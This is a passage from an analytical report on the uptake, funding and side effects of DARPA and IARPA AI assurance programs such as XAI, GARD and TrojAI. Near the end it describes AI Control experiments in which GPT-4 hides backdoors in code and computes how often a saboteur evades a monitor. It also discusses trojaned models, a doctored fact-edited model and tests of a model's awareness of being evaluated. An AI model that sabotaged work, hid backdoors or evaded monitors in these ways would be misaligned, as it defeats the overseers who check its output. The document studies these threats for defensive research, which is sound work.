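The table covers the main products of four finished programs. The AI Cyber Challenge's systems also still find flaws, mostly when run by the teams that built them.

| Product | The program's part in it | Latest release or event | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
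| Explainable AI Toolkit | Explainable AI paid for its creation | Version 0.14.2 of its image package, by February 2026 | Part of the Pentagon's AI testing software |
| Neural-network verification competition | Assured Autonomy was one of several funders | Seventh contest, July 2026 | 13 tools competed, and MATLAB supports the winner |
| Armory | GARD paid for the original | Original last changed in January 2024; successor's latest version dates from June 2024 | Part of the Pentagon's AI testing software; 61 public downloads in a month |
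| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | GARD paid for improvements to an IBM library | Version 1.20.1, July 2025 | About 27,700 downloads in 30 days of mid-2026 |
| TrojAI models and leaderboard | TrojAI paid for them | Leftover models released in May 2025 | Tests of detectors in the program's final report, January 2026 |

### Software for testing image models

IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 and moved it to the Linux Foundation in 2020. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Bruce Draper, manager of DARPA's GARD program, said only that the program had made ART "better".

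The *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on the download tracker pepy.tech lists 1.9 million total downloads. The number of users is much smaller, because a company's test servers may download the library again every time they run. Maintenance has slowed, and the *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page on releasealert.dev lists a critical security flaw in versions up to the latest release. Files that store AI models can contain program code, and one of the toolbox's components loads these files without blocking that code. Someone who used the component to test a stranger's model could run the stranger's code.

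Armory, the testbed that GARD created, has fared worse. Its developer, Two Six Technologies, replaced the original with a new version called armory-library. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy* promised quarterly releases, numbered by date. The latest version on DepScope's *armory-library* page is 24.6.1, so the public package seems to have gone more than two years without a release. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* lists three contributors to the code in the most recent year it covers and about 35 over the project's life.

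Public download counts may leave out the users DARPA cares about most. In 2023 Two Six began adapting Armory for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) that supplies software for testing AI models. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists Armory, ART and the Explainable AI Toolkit among JATIC's tools. It says the program would start with image classifiers and object detectors, the kinds of model GARD mostly studied.

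JATIC has also kept the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) in development. Kitware, which led the toolkit's creation under DARPA, announced a $2.2 million JATIC contract to continue work on it and on a second toolkit (Kitware, 2024). According to its documentation, XAITK draws saliency maps for image classifiers, object detectors and other systems. Users still need to check whether a map reflects what the model learned.

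Outsiders can't easily tell how often the military uses any of this research. CDAO's *Analytic Tools* page still listed JATIC in mid-2026. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office has since become the Super Intelligence Office and removed basic details about its priorities and structure from its website. The office said its existing programs would continue.

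### A contest and a collection of sabotaged models

The verification competition has support from outside DARPA. VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* traces it to a 2019 workshop. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges support from Assured Autonomy, the Air Force, the Navy and the National Science Foundation. By 2025, the French research institute CEA-List and the software company MathWorks were paying for the computing, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). DARPA's later ANSR program also contributes.

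Eleven teams took part in the contest in 2022, seven in 2023 and eleven in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that the organizers have published the software that runs the contest, so teams can test their tools on their own machines. The organizers have also adopted a more precise version of the shared language for stating what a verifier must prove. The old version left some details open, so different tools could interpret the same file differently.

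Engineers outside the contest can now use its results too. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) explains how to run the winning verifier on the collision-avoidance networks from MATLAB, the company's engineering software. DARPA's part in that verifier is unclear. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced one of its core methods, credits the NSF, Army and Air Force laboratories, and several companies, but not DARPA. The Air Force laboratory also manages contracts for DARPA, so DARPA may have contributed without being named.

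IARPA still links to TrojAI's models and leaderboard. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) added models that the testers had built but not released, and warned that some might be poorly trained. Some had failed testing because their planted triggers did not work reliably enough. These may be among the more useful models for new research, because TrojAI's detectors performed poorly on a set of language models that NIST had rejected for the same reason. It is less clear who uses the collection now that the program has ended.

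None of these products has an obvious role in the safety tests that frontier companies describe. Microsoft's February 2026 backdoor scanner uses an idea related to one SRI tried in TrojAI, but researchers often arrive at similar ideas separately. Microsoft built Counterfit, a 2021 tool for attacking AI models, partly on ART. In 2024 it released a different tool, PyRIT, for testing models that generate text and images.

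### Who paid for today's safety methods?

Companies train chatbots on human feedback so that they give answers people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out the modern version in 2017. People watched two short clips of an agent and picked the better one, and software learned a reward r that predicted their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

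If clip A has a reward of 2 and clip B a reward of 1, people should pick A about 73 percent of the time. The agent then learned to maximize predicted reward. Google owned DeepMind, and OpenAI was then a nonprofit that relied on donations, including $30 million that Open Philanthropy pledged in 2017.

DARPA's contribution to this method is older and less direct. To train simulated robots, Christiano's team used an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley had published in 2015. The Navy and the Army helped fund the Berkeley work, as did a DARPA award for young professors that wasn't part of an assurance program. OpenAI later simplified the algorithm and used the new version to train the forerunners of ChatGPT.

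The assurance programs contributed more to the study of model internals, because Explainable AI helped pay for MIT's work on labeling neurons and editing facts in language models. Companies and philanthropists paid for most of the later work. Anthropic used such research when testing its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, according to the model's 2025 system card. Testers suppressed internal features linked to the model recognizing that it is being tested, to see whether it would then behave worse.

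Red-teaming came to AI from the armed forces and computer security, but companies adapted it to language models on their own. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one language model write questions that might provoke harmful answers from another. The same year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attacks written by hired testers. Red teams also design attacks against a particular defense, a practice that draws heavily on Nicholas Carlini's research at Berkeley. Intel, the Air Force and the Hewlett Foundation supported that research before GARD began.

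Classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs grew out of spam filters and social media moderation, which companies had commercial reasons to fund. Anthropic trained its 2025 version on examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

Text watermarks have the clearest connection to GARD. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published an influential method in 2023 and listed GARD among many funders. In a simple version, the previous word determines a random split of the model's vocabulary into two halves, and the model favors words from the "green" half. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a detector that knows the rule can count the green words. Ordinary text should be about half green, so for a text of T words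 the detector computes

z = (number of green words − T/2) ÷ √(T/4).

If 140 of 200 words are green, z is about 5.7, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts. In 2024 Google DeepMind compared the Maryland method with the watermark it had deployed in its Gemini chatbot. Google's watermark works differently. GARD's call for proposals was about deceptive inputs, so DARPA probably hadn't planned this use.

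### Would the work have happened anyway?

Acknowledgments name a paper's funders but seldom give the amounts, and company researchers rarely list their salaries as funding. Acknowledgments also can't show what would have happened without a grant. No published bibliometric study appears to have measured how much of the research from DARPA's or IARPA's AI assurance programs is still in use.

The closest evidence concerns public research spending in general, much of it military. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared industries across rich countries and found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research increased privately funded research by roughly 5 percent. Public money therefore tended to add to private research rather than replace it. That average may not hold for AI safety, where companies' spending has grown quickly for other reasons.

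DARPA and IARPA funding probably mattered more for some products than for others. ART already existed, and the verification competition had other funders. TrojAI's collection is less likely to have been built without IARPA, because few others would have paid to train so many models just to test detectors, though they might have built something smaller. In 2022 Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ran their own trojan detection contest at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. TrojAI may have encouraged this contest, since its first round took place two years earlier.

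DARPA could help answer the question by letting researchers track what the bidders it rejected did next. If most of them found other funding and did similar work, the programs added less than their publications suggest. The comparison would be imperfect because program managers presumably chose the proposals they thought were better.

Some people the programs supported have gone on to other safety research:

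- David Bau, whose group at MIT received Explainable AI money, now leads an NSF-funded project at Northeastern University that lets researchers study the internals of large open models.
- Kevin Meng, who worked with Bau on editing facts in language models, moved to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.
- Aounon Kumar, who worked on GARD's theory of randomized smoothing, later helped design a filter for language models. It deletes words from a prompt and blocks the prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. If an attacker has added no more words than the filter can delete, one of those versions is the original harmful request.
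- Taylor Johnson, whose university had an Assured Autonomy contract, still chairs the verification competition with Stanley Bak.

A talented student who joins a DARPA project would often have found another grant, so these careers are only weak evidence that the programs enlarged the field. Carlini's career is even weaker evidence because he was already a leading expert before GARD began. He worked on the deliberately broken defenses that Google contributed to the program and joined Anthropic in 2025.

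### Short programs or a change in technology?

One possible reason for the limited uptake is that programs end before their tools have many users, and nobody pays to maintain them. Another is that the programs mostly built tools for small networks that each do one job, while frontier companies now train large general models.

If tools fell out of use because they lost funding, a tool should lose users when its program ends unless it finds another sponsor. If they fell out of use because the technology changed, tools for small networks should have started losing users soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, even where funding continued.

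The evidence is mixed. Armory found a new sponsor in 2023 and still has few public users, which counts against the funding explanation. Microsoft's release of PyRIT fits the technology explanation. The verification competition lost teams between 2022 and 2023, around the time Assured Autonomy was ending, so either explanation could account for the drop. The recovery in 2026 is harder to explain by technology alone, because the competition's networks are still tiny compared with frontier models. AI coding tools may have helped by making verifiers much quicker to build, as they did with Vibecheck.

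Download records could provide a better test. The main public index of Python software has kept them for years, so a researcher could compare Armory with Foolbox, a similar library from the University of Tübingen that GARD did not fund. Suppose Armory's downloads in 2025 were 20 percent of their 2022 level. If Foolbox's had fallen to 25 percent, most of the decline would be common to both, which would suggest that a change in the technology caused it. If Foolbox's had fallen only to 80 percent, the end of GARD would be the more likely cause.

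The comparison would mean little if Armory never had many outside users. About 180 people have bookmarked the original on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, compared with about 6,000 for ART. DARPA wanted Armory mainly so that GARD's evaluators could test GARD's defenses. In the notice retiring the original version, everyone outside the program was told to use its successor.

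## Do the programs advance AI capabilities as a by-product?

The assurance programs have probably done little to make the most capable AI models more capable. They are more likely to affect how soon and how widely armed forces use AI. Either effect counts as a capability by-product of research meant to make AI safer.

Assurance research might improve a model's performance directly, yield tools that help attackers as well as defenders, or remove doubts that had kept a system out of use. Removing doubts can let an organization do something new even if the system performs no better. Suppose an army keeps ten self-driving supply trucks on a test range because its safety board doesn't trust them to brake in time. New tests convince the board, and the army buys a thousand trucks with the same software.

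### Does training a model to explain itself improve it?

The leaders of DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) had expected explainability to reduce accuracy, but came to think it could sometimes improve accuracy. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) argued in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that training a model to explain itself gives it extra guidance, because it learns which evidence should support an answer as well as the answer itself. They added that this may not hold in every case.

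The clearest numbers come from systems that answer questions about photographs. Such a system can often answer correctly without using the photograph. If most bananas in its training data are yellow, it can answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's color, and it will be wrong about the green ones. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this problem by making the most common answers in the test different from those in training. For questions about sports, the most common answer might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test.

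Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make a model look at the right part of the picture. DARPA was one of several funders. In earlier research, people had answered questions about blurred photographs by sharpening only the parts they needed, which showed where a person would look. The HINT team calculated how sensitive the model's answer was to each region r of a photograph, much as a saliency map does, and called this α(r). They then found every pair of regions that the model and the people ranked in opposite orders, and trained the model to reduce

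Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λ × (ordinary error in the answer),

where the sum covers those pairs and λ sets the weight on getting the answer right. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5 to 46.7 percent, though the team had human data for only 6 percent of the training examples. On the standard test, accuracy rose from 62.9 to 63.4 percent.

XAI itself funded a similar method, which Wu and Mooney presented in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019). It penalizes a model when the most important region of a picture supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one. Its published score on VQA-CP was 49.5 percent, about nine points above the same kind of baseline.

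Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) cast doubt on whether these results support the program's leaders. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, they repeated both methods with useless hints, pointing the models at irrelevant regions and then at random ones that changed throughout training. Accuracy rose by almost exactly as much as with the original hints. They also got 48.9 percent accuracy from a method that used no hints and penalized the model for every answer, right or wrong.

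Shrestha and colleagues think the extra training made the models forget which answers had been common. This helps on a test designed so that relying on common answers lowers the score, but it hurts elsewhere. When they trained HINT only on the examples with human data, accuracy on the standard test fell from 64.4 to 61.3 percent. It rose slightly only when they trained on all the examples, as the original team had.

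The idea may still have merit. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the software that describes the picture to these models often misses the object in question, so looking in the right place doesn't help. When they corrected for this, they found that such methods could work much better. Explanations can also help a network that learns one task after another, which tends to lose the earlier ones. In *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020) found that such a network forgot less when they stored explanations of its old decisions and trained it to keep the same reasons. This would help any system that keeps learning in the field, which is one of AI Forge's goals.

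Language models later improved a great deal by writing out their reasoning, but that work came mainly from research at companies. Interpretability research can also advance capabilities directly, by helping people design better models. When Stanford researchers built a language model called H3 in 2022, they used small tests based on Anthropic's work on "induction heads", the parts of a model that continue a repeated pattern. This example has no obvious link to DARPA's XAI program, however.

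### Weighing safety gains against capability gains

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that researchers who claim to have made a model safer should measure how their method affects both a safety score and ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard images. A method that raises both has what they call a capabilities externality. They want safety research to improve what they loosely call the ratio of safety to capability, preferably without changing general capability, because a smarter model can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

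Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, approached the problem from the other direction and asked whether more capable models automatically score better on safety tests. They combined twelve tests of general ability into one capability score per language model, ranked the models by it, and compared that ranking with the ranking on each safety test. With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

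ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.8. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, two tests of general ability typically had a correlation of about 0.68 with each other.

Scores on about half of the safety tests in "Safetywashing" correlated closely with capability. A company could raise those scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

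The correlation between image robustness and ordinary accuracy was 0.98 for photographs that are naturally hard to recognize, but −0.42 for images that an attacker has altered. Better models therefore gain the first kind of robustness without separate work. GARD worked on attacks, which general progress wasn't going to solve.

These correlations can't settle the question about by-products, though. They show whether more capable models tend to be safer, not whether safety methods make models more capable. To test that, researchers have to apply a safety method to a model and measure how both its safety and its capabilities change. The table lists such results for work that the programs at least partly funded.

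| Method | Effect on the problem it targets | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| HINT, as first published | +7.2 points on VQA-CP | +0.5 points |
| HINT, as repeated by Shrestha and colleagues | +8.1 points on VQA-CP | −3.1 points |
| Self-Critical Reasoning (XAI), as repeated by Shrestha and colleagues | +9.0 points on VQA-CP | −3.1 points |
| Liu and colleagues' defense against patches (GARD) | +30.6 points under attack | No loss |
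| Trojan detectors (TrojAI) | Found most trojans in blind tests | None, since the model doesn't change |

GARD and TrojAI appear to have done little to advance capabilities. Even the methods that change a model, such as adversarial training and trojan removal, usually make it somewhat less accurate. In a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks similarly judged that trojan research was unlikely to affect general capabilities and that almost no robustness methods for images improved ordinary accuracy. They also wrote that transparency research was having no effect on capabilities, and they repeated a harsher criticism that DARPA had spent tens of millions of dollars on it without any solid results. That criticism is overstated, given MIT's work on labeling and editing neurons, but it weighs against the fear that XAI sped up AI.

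HINT is harder to classify because a model that checks the color of the banana instead of guessing is safer and also a better model. Before calculating any ratio, someone has to decide which kind of improvement counts as safety, and a research team has an interest in that decision.

The choice of score also affects how closely a safety test tracks general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models read records of what AI agents did and say whether the behavior was unsafe. Across 20 models, scores on harmful and harmless records together had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general-knowledge exam. For the same models, the correlation was 0.16 when the score counted only how often a model correctly cleared the harmless records. That second figure had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested, so small samples can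 be very misleading.

The evidence for AI agents in general is mixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes improvements in safety and capability as only partly correlated. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early signs from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

One of AI Forge's challenges could have a larger direct effect on AI capabilities than anything in the older programs. DARPA wants ways to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research beyond human expertise, including automated judges that people can rely on. Supervisors would need such judges, but companies could also train a better AI scientist by rewarding it whenever a judge approved its work. Ren and colleagues found a related overlap in GPQA, a set of hard science questions whose makers hoped it would help people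 supervise superhuman AI. Models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.78 with their general capability.

### Tools that also help attackers

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used the fact-editing method that XAI had helped fund at MIT to alter an open language model so that it gave Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The model's other answers stayed much the same. The company then posted the model online to show how easily someone could spread a doctored one.

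Other programs deliberately produced attack tools, because testing a defense requires them. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory released software that researchers use to create test models containing trojans. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which GARD helped expand, is partly a collection of attacks, and SABER's red team is developing new attacks against military systems. Criminals as well as maintainers can use the AI Cyber Challenge's systems to find software flaws.

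For AI in cyberdefense, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest favoring research on tools that are hard to use for attacks, such as malware detectors, over software that automatically breaks into systems to look for weaknesses. The AI Cyber Challenge does not meet this standard, because its systems earned points for proving that a flaw existed, usually by triggering it. Supporters of the challenge would say that the standard excludes the most useful defensive tool.

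Most of these tools probably gave attackers little they didn't already have. Academics had published the main attacks on image models before GARD began, and an attacker doesn't need TrojAI's software to plant a trojan. SABER may be different, since it works on real sensors and vehicles and some of its results are classified.

### What DARPA builds when capability is the goal

DARPA has often deliberately funded AI capabilities. From 1983 to 1993 it spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a program that aimed at machine intelligence. Its three showcase projects were a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman concluded that the program never achieved machine intelligence. It did fund new kinds of parallel computers and early self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University.

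In 2003 DARPA began funding CALO, a project to build an office assistant that learns. SRI International led the project and later spun off Siri, a company that Apple bought in 2010. CALO was part of a larger program on learning assistants managed by David Gunning, who later designed the XAI program.

TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) credits DARPA's driving contests with helping to make today's self-driving cars possible. In 2004 the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished a similar course in 2005, and six finished a 2007 contest in a mock city. Google hired several of the contestants for the project that became Waymo.

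XAI, GARD and TrojAI don't much resemble DARPA's older programs, such as the driving contests. Their teams mostly studied models that other people had designed, and no team had to deliver a machine that did a new job. The AI Cyber Challenge is more like the driving contests, because it offered prizes for a complete system that worked without human help, and competitors delivered one. ANSR and CLARA also partly resemble the older programs, since their teams are building new kinds of AI system, which they hope to make easier to verify.

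A program with a small budget can still have a large effect. CALO reportedly cost about $150 million, not vastly more than the upper end of XAI's planned spending. But few companies were investing heavily in digital assistants or self-driving cars in 2003, so DARPA could start work that would otherwise have come later. Frontier companies now spend many times DARPA's whole budget on research, and an assurance program would change their models much only if it found an idea they had missed. That can happen, as it did with the Berkeley algorithm that a DARPA award helped fund and OpenAI later adapted, but it shouldn't be expected from a program that studies how stickers on stop signs fool image classifiers.

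### Evidence as permission to deploy

The first argument that the programs affect deployment comes from the agencies' stated aims. Gunning told AFCEA that for some military and medical users it is vital to know exactly how an AI system approached a decision. DARPA presents AI Forge as a test of the hypothesis that research on interpretability, control and robustness can speed adoption by industry and federal agencies. DARPA says in the program's first list of challenges that better records of where a system's parts came from would let AI be "deployed at scale with both speed and confidence".

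The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, required rigorous testing in realistic conditions. Many of these weapons also had to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Under a rule like that, convincing tests costing a few million dollars could decide whether a much larger program goes ahead.

There are cases in which assurance work came before a system entered service:

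- The F-16 fighter has software that takes over the controls when it calculates that the plane is about to hit the ground. Pilots feared that it would interfere with normal flying. Engineers from the Air Force and NASA spent years showing that it rarely would, and the Air Force fielded it in 2014. It has since saved at least ten pilots.
- DARPA launched the Sea Hunter, a ship that can sail without a crew, in 2016. The agency and its contractor Leidos tested whether the ship's software obeyed the international rules for avoiding collisions, and the Navy took it over in 2018.
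- DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program measured how far pilots trust AI while also developing AI that can dogfight. In September 2023 its software flew a modified F-16 against one with a human pilot. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a related DARPA contest of simulated dogfights, held in 2020, when they discuss how people might turn AI into a weapon.

None of these systems is known to have depended on XAI, Assured Autonomy, GARD or TrojAI. The military also wanted all three before the tests, so the fact that it fielded them afterward doesn't prove that it did so because of the evidence.

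Armed forces also deploy AI without waiting for assurance. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a version of Google's Gemini chatbot to about three million military and civilian staff, although researchers could still explain only some of what a large language model does. The Pentagon evidently did not need the doubts that XAI was meant to remove to be settled before it adopted AI for office work. Assurance probably matters most for aircraft, weapons and classified data, where a rule or a wary official can stop a project.

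### Safer weapons or more weapons?

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a rough formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Assurance research mostly reduces vulnerability, meaning how easily things go wrong, but it increases exposure if it also leads to wider use. Suppose an army has ten self-driving trucks, and each has an accident once in 1,000 trips. Better software cuts that to once in 10,000, and the army expands to 1,000 trucks. Accidents by self-driving trucks then rise tenfold, because there are a hundred times as many trucks and each is ten times safer. But if the 990 added trucks replaced human drivers who had an accident once in 2,000 trips, the army's total accidents fall by about four-fifths.

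A lot depends on whether the AI replaces something more dangerous or adds something new. Supply trucks are mostly a replacement, but a swarm of armed drones that picks its own targets might let a country fight where it would never have sent soldiers.

People who favor reliable military AI argue that armies will use autonomous weapons anyway, and that assurance makes the weapons less likely to hit the wrong target. They can point to Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American jet and killed three airmen. Better testing and crew training might have prevented this. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war more consistently than frightened or angry soldiers.

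Opponents reply that their main objections apply even to reliable weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, however accurate it is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that such weapons could let a few people kill on a scale that once required an army. Reliability makes that danger worse. By the opponents' standards, research that leads a review board to approve a weapon sooner has done harm, even if every claim in the assurance case is true.

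The argument depends largely on whether the military would have fielded the same weapon at about the same time without the research. If so, the research mainly prevents accidents. If a review would otherwise have blocked the weapon, the research is partly responsible for whatever the weapon does. The Pentagon's record suggests that both happen, but the Pentagon doesn't publish enough about its reviews for outsiders to tell how often.

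Faster deployment is more dangerous when the evidence for a system's reliability is weak. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier deployment. They answered in 2022 that this was mainly a problem for the future, because many companies had no credible safety effort at all. But there were already examples in explainable AI, XAI's own field, where explanations can make people accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right. If an explanation tool reassured a commander but didn't make the system more reliable, it would speed up deployment without improving safety.

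Good assurance work can also keep a system out of service. TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing software, failed nearly half its test runs. Nobody planned to deploy it, but a safety board would have good reason to reject a real product with the same results. How much the programs speed up deployment therefore depends partly on how often their tests find problems and on whether anyone with the power to stop a system acts on them.

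## When are these agencies good partners for AI safety?

DARPA can be a good partner for safety research that outsiders can test within a few years and that the military has its own reasons to want. It is a much worse fit for open-ended questions and international teams. IARPA has become a less promising partner, because the government has heavily cut IARPA's parent office since 2025 and the agency now concentrates on delivering intelligence tools quickly.

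### One official with a large budget

Supporters of working with the agencies often start with how much one program manager can do. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, managed DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program in the early 2010s. In *Serving as a DARPA PM*, Fisher (2021) encouraged other researchers to apply for the job, which she called "a very long lever arm". She wrote that a manager can create a program much bigger than any a professor could run at a university.

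HACMS is also a good example of DARPA backing an idea that many engineers thought impractical. Its teams used mathematical proofs to make the software of drones and helicopters hard to hack. DARPA gave attackers control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, and they could not reach the flight controls from there. David Dalrymple, who designed Britain's Safeguarded AI program, cites HACMS in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) as proof that verified software can be "meaningfully secure". Few funders accept a high risk of failure to get such results, but DARPA tells applicants in *What is a Program Manager?* that it works "in realms where failure is probable".

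People who worry about catastrophic risks have held senior jobs at these agencies. Jason Matheny published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, joined IARPA in 2009, and directed it from 2015 to 2018. IARPA presented TrojAI to bidders a few months after he left, though it is unclear how much his concerns influenced the decision to start the program.

The agencies can also do things that a philanthropist would find difficult, such as getting frontier companies and government agencies to agree on a list of problems, as DARPA did for AI Forge. A foundation could, however, pay for hidden tests like TrojAI's.

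### Advantage over whom?

Critics object first to the agencies' purpose. DARPA exists to create technological surprise as well as prevent it, and ODNI wrote in a 2026 job posting that IARPA's research could give the country "an overwhelming intelligence advantage over future adversaries". That purpose is a poor fit for some safety research. If a Chinese company lost control of a powerful model, Americans could be harmed, so the United States would want Chinese developers to have the best control methods. An agency that judges research by the advantage it gives over China has little reason to share those methods.

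Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even talking about AI as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation between countries harder. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued that AI companies and safety organizations had replaced established safety engineering with vaguer methods, which helped the military adopt AI under weaker standards. Their criticism doesn't fit Assured Autonomy well, because the program relied on proofs, monitors and assurance cases, all from traditional safety engineering. It is more relevant to AI Forge, which aims to speed up adoption and has no public details yet on how strictly its results will be tested.

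Some researchers won't work with the military at all. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google did not renew the contract. DARPA's current director, Stephen Winchell, was Maven's chief engineer.

### Who can publish, and who can take part?

NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, says that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied science of the kind researchers ordinarily publish. If the government needs to keep such work secret, it is supposed to classify it. A university with a DARPA contract for fundamental research can therefore normally publish its findings.

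Other Pentagon contracts usually bar the contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the work without written approval. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release. A safety researcher should therefore find out which kind of contract DARPA is offering before signing.

DARPA publicly released the testing tools from GARD, one of its two programs on deceiving AI models, but plans to classify some of the work in the other, SABER. Secrecy has reduced university research before. In 2005 DARPA told a Senate committee that its funding for university computer science had fallen partly because it was paying for less unclassified research on information security.

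There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a working attack on a vehicle that soldiers are using. But if a flaw in one company's model is kept secret, other companies won't know to look for the same flaw in theirs.

Citizenship rules are another obstacle. IARPA's program managers must be US citizens, and in 2020 IARPA also required candidates to pass a background investigation and take a polygraph test. These rules apply to staff. Research teams can often include foreigners, but the terms vary by call. Granted's *DARPA & Defense* (2026), a page from a company that helps people apply for grants, reports that the graduate-student option in one DARPA call from October 2026 now requires US citizenship. More than half of the people who earn computer science doctorates in the United States are on temporary visas, so such a rule would exclude many students who might do the research.

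Researchers also have to consider the administration's disputes with AI companies. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute wasn't about DARPA's research, but AI Forge's teams are supposed to rely on companies for models and computing, so a similar one could interrupt a one-year project.

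### Treating the model as the attacker

Most of the agencies' programs assumed that the danger came from an outside attacker or an unreliable component. A misaligned model is neither, but researchers can treat it as an attacker in tests. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research developed this approach in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed that a capable model was trying to sabotage its work and asked whether the safeguards around it would hold.

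In the experiments, GPT-4 played the untrusted model and tried to hide backdoors in programs it wrote. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, rated how suspicious each program looked. Human reviewers could check only a few of the programs, so the researchers measured how often the backdoors would go undetected.

Suppose reviewers can check 20 of every 1,000 programs, and the monitor places a sabotaged program among the 20 most suspicious 60 percent of the time. If reviewers recognize every backdoor they look at and each attempt is independent, a model that tries ten times has a chance of

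0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 percent,

of escaping notice every time. A model that tries once has a 40 percent chance. The safeguard therefore works much better against a persistent saboteur than against a patient one that waits for a single important opportunity.

DARPA knows how to run this kind of research, which has a threat model, a red team and a score. But the score is reliable only if the red team is at least as good at sabotage as the model it imitates. That condition will become harder to meet as models improve, and a model may find a trick that no human or weaker model thought of.

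Other lines of work carry over to varying degrees.

| Work the agencies have funded | Use against a misaligned model | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verified or repaired software | Makes it harder for a model to break out of the computer it runs on | Harm done through work the model is allowed to do |
| Testing with attacks adapted to the defense | Gives a more honest estimate of how well monitors work | Tricks beyond the testers' ability |
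| Switching off features inside a model | May reveal what actually drives its behavior | Goals that researchers can't connect to any feature |
| Monitors for unfamiliar inputs | Can trigger a safe fallback in unusual situations | Deliberate misbehavior in a familiar situation |
| Trojan detectors | May find hidden behavior with a simple trigger | A goal with no fixed trigger or response |
| Training against small image changes | Very little | The model's own choice to misbehave |
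| Matching a decision-maker's profile | Very little, if the model has a reason to pretend | A model that matches the profile only while people are testing it |

The first row is probably the safest investment. A proof that a firewall blocks certain traffic applies equally to a foreign spy and to a model trying to copy itself elsewhere, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's goals. It applies only if the firewall's specification covers the route the intruder takes.

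Work on where unwanted goals come from fits the agencies least, because a program manager would struggle to set a pass mark for it.

### A secure DARPA and a shrinking parent for IARPA

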